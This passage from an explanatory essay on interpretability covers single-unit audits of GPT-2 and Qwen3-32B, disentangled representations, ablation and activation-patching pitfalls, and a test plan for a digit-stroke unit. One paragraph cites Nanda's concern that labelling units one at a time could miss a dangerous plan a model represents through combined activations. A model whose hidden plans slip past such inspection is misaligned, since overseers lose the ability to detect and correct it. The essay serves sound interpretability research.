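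He supports this with figures from two models. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 units in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports. His figures for Qwen3-32B, a newer model, count "neuron poles", which are the positive and negative sides of a unit's activation. He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are unexplained.

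The sample of 500 is large enough, since with random sampling the margin of error around 70% is only about four percentage points. The definition of "one main meaning" is a more serious concern. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines this too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. In the "diy" unit, for example, each step in the chain makes sense, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated.

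In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the essay important but overstated, and warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. They come from different models and methods. Cammarata himself calls the Qwen audit preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. A technical companion paper was still to come when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

Nanda also doubts that understanding most of what each unit does would be enough to make a model safe. He suggests that a person might correctly label one unit "pointed objects" and another "socks" and still miss a dangerous plan that the model represents by activating both together. This is an objection to the hope that labels for single units would give a complete picture, more than to the audit itself.

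The audit also needs to compare units with random directions, as the digit experiment did. If raters who accept related offshoots would also find one main job in nearly 90% of random directions, the audit's figure is little evidence that units are special. This could well matter, because in BERT people found patterns about as often for random directions as for units. The gap might be much larger in Qwen, since there is more reason to expect the axes to be special for MLP units than for the coordinates that the BERT study examined. To measure the gap, one could rotate the activations of Qwen's MLP layers and repeat the audit on the new axes, without telling the raters which axes were which.

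## Whether a coordinate follows a factor such as slant, and what it does in the network

Even a blind audit of rotated axes would only show how a unit's examples look to people. A unit labelled "lower round stroke" might mostly follow pen thickness, or it might follow the stroke but have no effect on the network's answer. Researchers change one property of the input at a time to see what the unit follows, and change the unit itself to see how the network's output is affected.

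### What a unit ignores

A disentangled representation of handwriting could have a coordinate that follows slant and ignores the other factors of variation, such as thickness and the identity of the digit. If x(s, t, d) is an image of digit d with slant s and thickness t, this coordinate satisfies

φᵢ(x(s, t, d)) = h(s),

where h rises or falls steadily with s. Changing the thickness or the digit would leave this coordinate exactly where it was.

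Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, had worked on the "ignores" half of this definition four years earlier. In *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (2009), he and his colleagues counted a unit as firing when its activation passed a threshold set for that unit. They took inputs that made the unit fire, transformed them, for instance by rotating them, and measured how often it still fired. They then divided this rate by the unit's firing rate on ordinary inputs. A unit that fires on 1% of ordinary images and 60% of the rotated copies scores 60 for rotation. A unit that fires on every input scores only 1, even though it also fires on every rotated copy.

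"Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks" found that features became modestly more invariant with depth in stacked autoencoders trained on natural images, and substantially more so in convolutional deep belief nets. A high invariance score shows only which changes a unit ignores. For example, a unit for round strokes should score highly when the strokes get thicker and poorly when they get straighter.

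### Changing one code at a time

Datasets of real handwriting rarely contain the same 6 at ten different slants, but a network that generates images can produce them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Nothing in this training makes any one of the random numbers control a property we could name.

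Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, gave the generator an extra goal. They set aside a few of its inputs as a code c and rewarded the generator when a further network could read the code back from the image x. The reward approximates the mutual information

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image and H(c | x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a code with ten equally likely values, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30. On MNIST the reward quickly reached this value, so the image gave the code away almost completely. In an ordinary GAN, the images revealed little about the code.

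The main MNIST experiment in the InfoGAN paper used one code with ten values and two continuous codes between −1 and 1, without labels. Each code was then changed in turn while all other inputs stayed fixed. Changing the ten-valued code mostly switched between digits. With each of its values matched to a digit, this code classified MNIST images with a 5% error rate. One continuous code made the digits lean left or right, and the other made them narrower or wider. Both still worked between −2 and 2, twice the range used in training. In an ordinary GAN, changing the ten-valued code produced no clearly meaningful change.

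These rows are better evidence than top-activating images because they cover a code's whole range and hold the other inputs fixed. But Chen and colleagues mention that the generator also adjusted details such as thickness as it tilted or widened a digit, to keep the result natural, so changing the slant code can also change thickness. They also varied the continuous codes only one at a time. Raising both at once should make a digit lean and widen, which might look just as smooth and sensible. And the researchers designed these codes as inputs for this purpose, so the rows show that coordinates for slant and width are possible on MNIST, not that the hidden units of a digit classifier behave this way.

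Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, started from the variational autoencoder, which learns a code by compressing images. For each image x, an encoder gives every coordinate of the code z a mean and a spread, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a z drawn from that range. The β-VAE minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The second term measures how far q(z | x), the distribution the encoder outputs for x, is from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior, which is usually a standard normal in every coordinate. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder, and a larger β penalizes information in the code more heavily. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as limiting the capacity of the code, which encourages the model to put separate factors in separate coordinates.

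Higgins and colleagues consider their method more stable to train than InfoGAN. Their method has one setting to tune, β, which they suggest choosing with weakly labelled data or by looking at the pictures. Either way, a person's idea of the right factors slightly influences the result.

### Why images alone cannot pick the axes

That influence may be unavoidable. Suppose a decoder g makes digits from two numbers, z₁ for slant and z₂ for width, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The probability density of a pair is proportional to

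exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. If we rotate every pair by an orthogonal matrix Q, the cloud of pairs looks exactly the same. Now define a second decoder, g′(z) = g(Qᵀz), which undoes the rotation before it draws, much like the rotations that a linear layer can absorb. It produces the same digits with the same probabilities. But if Q turns the axes by 45 degrees, each of its coordinates controls a mixture of slant and width. No collection of images, however large, can tell us which decoder made it.

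In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem arises for any prior in which two or more factors are independent and have a density, not only for the normal distribution. For every such prior, infinitely many other models produce the same images using coordinates that each depend on all the original factors, so a representation that is disentangled for one model is entangled for the others.

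This also works for InfoGAN's continuous codes, which have a different prior. Both are uniform between −1 and 1, so they fill a square, and rotating them directly would change its outline. Instead, we can convert each code to a normal distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The pair (0.68, 0) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), then (0.52, 0.52). The new codes fill the square evenly too, and a suitably altered generator would draw the same digits from them. Each pair of codes can be recovered exactly from the other, so the mutual information with the image is also the same.

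Yet InfoGAN did learn coordinates that follow slant and width. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello's group, allows for this. The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary data, but real data has structure, and some models may naturally learn the true factors. The β-VAE has one bias of this kind, because its standard encoder gives each coordinate a separate spread. If it encodes slant to within 0.1 and width only to within 1, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes the errors in the two coordinates correlated, which the encoder cannot represent. If both spreads are equal, the errors stay uncorrelated and the rotation makes no difference.

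Such preferences proved unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The methods achieved what their training losses rewarded, but how well they disentangled the factors depended heavily on the settings and the random start. The researchers found no dependable way to pick out the good models without labels. They also did not find that more disentangled representations clearly reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

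Later work has made the extra assumptions explicit. In *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning*, Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er (2026) fix the axes through the training loss. Their network must do its task with the first coordinate alone, then with the first two, and so on up to all of them. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 1. Rebuilding the data from the first alone leaves an error of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 5 and the first alone leaves an error of 5, so rotating the axes now changes the loss. For a linear autoencoder with directions at right angles, they prove that this loss determines every axis up to its sign, as long as no two directions have equal variance.

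Talukder and colleagues also trained a digit classifier in this way and tested how well each coordinate alone could separate the ten digits. The ranking of coordinates by average size almost matched their ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.956. A penalty that also orders the coordinates but ignores the task gave a correlation of 0.850. So training can produce unique and useful axes, but they aren't necessarily factors. A coordinate that separates digits well may have nothing to do with slant, and they point out that the same network would learn other axes from a different loss.

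### Switching units off

None of this shows whether a network uses a coordinate. The usual test is ablation, in which researchers fix a unit's activation, normally at zero, and measure how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to ask whether units that respond mostly to one class matter more than others. They measured each unit's selectivity as

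(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that treats all classes alike and 1 for a unit that is active for only one class.

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" compares each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing it. In a fully connected network for MNIST, the correlation was only 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. The paper warns that studying selective units, or the inputs that excite a unit most, may be misleading.

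However, they measured selectivity for classes, not features, a limit they acknowledge. The difference is large for strokes, because several digits can share one. A perfect detector of lower round strokes might output 4 for every 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 and nothing for the other digits. Its favourite class would average 4 and the remaining nine 1.78, so its selectivity would be only 0.38. A perfect detector of 6s would score 1. The finding is therefore little evidence about units that detect strokes.

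Removing a unit can also greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that recognises 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to reduce accuracy more on the class it affected most, but less overall.

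With 365 classes, removing any unit or direction will hurt some class by chance, so the comparison with random directions matters here too. To remove a random direction, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes, set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back. In both an AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more than removing a random direction. The difference in overall accuracy was small. This is good evidence that units in these layers have specialised effects, and it doesn't depend on people describing pictures.

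How specialised single units become depends on training. With dropout, which randomly switched off half of that layer's units at each training step, single units became much less important to particular classes, and fewer of them matched a labelled concept.

Removing one unit can also fail to reveal a function that several units share. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* summarises another reply to Morcos's group, which found selectivity mildly beneficial by removing many units together. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided the problem by training networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity. In a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2%. Even mixtures of units chosen to be as selective as possible became less selective, so the network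 hadn't simply moved the selectivity off the unit axes.

Networks can thus work with very little class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use its selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data.

### Ski resorts, trees and doors

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined ablation with Network Dissection's labels. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier and recorded the effect on every class. For ski resorts, the four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

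The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effects below on other images. Chance accuracy for telling ski resorts from all other scenes is 50%.

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

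Removing the 20 most important units for a scene class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0%, averaged over all classes. The units' labels also fit their effects, since a person would look for snow and mountains too. This match is stronger evidence than a label alone, although houses and trees would also have seemed reasonable for many other scenes. The results support the view that the network relies on a small group of units for each class, rather than one unit for each concept.

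In a generator, we can see a unit's effect directly in the images. Bau and colleagues took a GAN that draws churches and switched off the 20 units in one layer that best matched trees. Over 10,000 images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings were still there, and the generator filled in the walls and windows behind the missing trees. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

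Switching on 20 door units added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, but almost never to a tree or the sky. "Door unit" is a fair description of what these units contribute, but whether a door appears depends on the rest of the network.

### When an effect misleads

An effect on the output seems to prove that the network uses a direction, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can fail. They studied activation patching, which copies part of the network's state from one input to another. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a and b are a layer's activations for these two inputs, patching along a direction v of length 1 replaces b with

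b + (⟨a, v⟩ − ⟨b, v⟩)v.

If the model now answers "Paris" for the Colosseum, it is tempting to conclude that v stores the location.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first differs between two inputs, but the next layer ignores it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both inputs. Neither coordinate carries the difference to the output, so information about location reaches the output by some other route.

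| State of the layer | Activations | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Colosseum | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Colosseum, patched along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Colosseum, patched along (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Colosseum, patched along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching either coordinate by itself has no effect. Patching along the diagonal uses the difference in the first coordinate to raise the second, which sends the next layer a signal that neither input produces. The effect therefore comes from the patch itself. Copying the Eiffel Tower's entire state would send the next layer 0, so a direction is suspect if patching it has a larger effect than patching its whole layer.

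Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model, in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, where the output weights map many directions to zero. In the same task they also found a direction that did carry the information, and they confirmed this by tracing how the model used it.

The risk is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction has the desired effect. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed arbitrarily complicated functions to map a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Interventions on language models with random weights then matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time, though these models couldn't do the task. Picking a unit in advance leaves much less room for such misleading matches, but forcing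 the unit to a value it never normally takes can still activate a dormant pathway.

Ablation can also make a unit seem useless when the network normally relies on it, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for its removal.

### Testing a lower-round-stroke unit

Suppose the top ten images for a hidden unit in an MNIST classifier all have a round stroke at the bottom. Before looking at any more activations, the researchers should write down what counts as such a stroke. They could then make the following measurements.

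| Measurement | Result that fits the label | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations across the test set, against blind ratings of how round the bottom of each digit is | Activation rises with roundness over the whole range | The relationship holds only among the top images |
| Average activation for each digit | High for 0, 3, 5, 6 and 8 | High for 6s alone |
| Bend the bottom stroke from straight to round, with the same amount of ink | Activation rises steadily | Activation hardly changes |
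| Change thickness, slant or width, but keep the stroke round | Activation hardly changes | Activation changes as much as when the stroke bends |
| Erase the bottom stroke, or erase everything else | Activation falls without the stroke and stays high with the stroke alone | Activation depends on the rest of the digit |
| Switch the unit off | The network mistakes more 8s for 9s, but does as well as before on 1s and 7s | The extra errors have nothing to do with bottom strokes |
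| On images of 9, set the unit to its usual value for 8s | The output for 8 gains on the output for 9 | The outputs stay the same, or unrelated digits gain |

The second row distinguishes a stroke detector from a digit detector. It would also expose the random direction in the made-up layer of ten clusters, whose top images were nearly all 6s. The average scores of the 3s, 5s and 8s along that direction were due to chance.

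InfoGAN's slant code would be a poor way to make the edits for the fourth row because it also changes thickness. Shifting each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height changes the slant and keeps the amount of ink almost constant. Small edits are more informative because large edits of any kind produce digits unlike those in MNIST.

Failing the tests in the last two rows wouldn't make the label wrong. The unit could follow round strokes perfectly while the next layer gives it tiny weights, or while several similar units do the same job. Switching off the whole group would help to separate these cases. If the network then recognises 8s less well, the units do the same job. The researchers should also fix the units at their average activation instead of zero, since Morcos and colleagues found that the two methods give different results.

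Finally, the researchers should repeat every measurement for the other units in the layer and for a few hundred random directions. Switching off a direction v of length 1 means replacing φ(x) with φ(x) − ⟨φ(x), v⟩v. The test set contains only about 1,000 images of each digit, so a rise of one percentage point in the error rate on 8s is about ten more misclassified images. The random directions would show how often a change of that size happens anyway. An untrained copy of the network would show which of the first five results require learning. If the unit passes these tests but random directions pass just as often, the unit's label is accurate but its axis isn't special.
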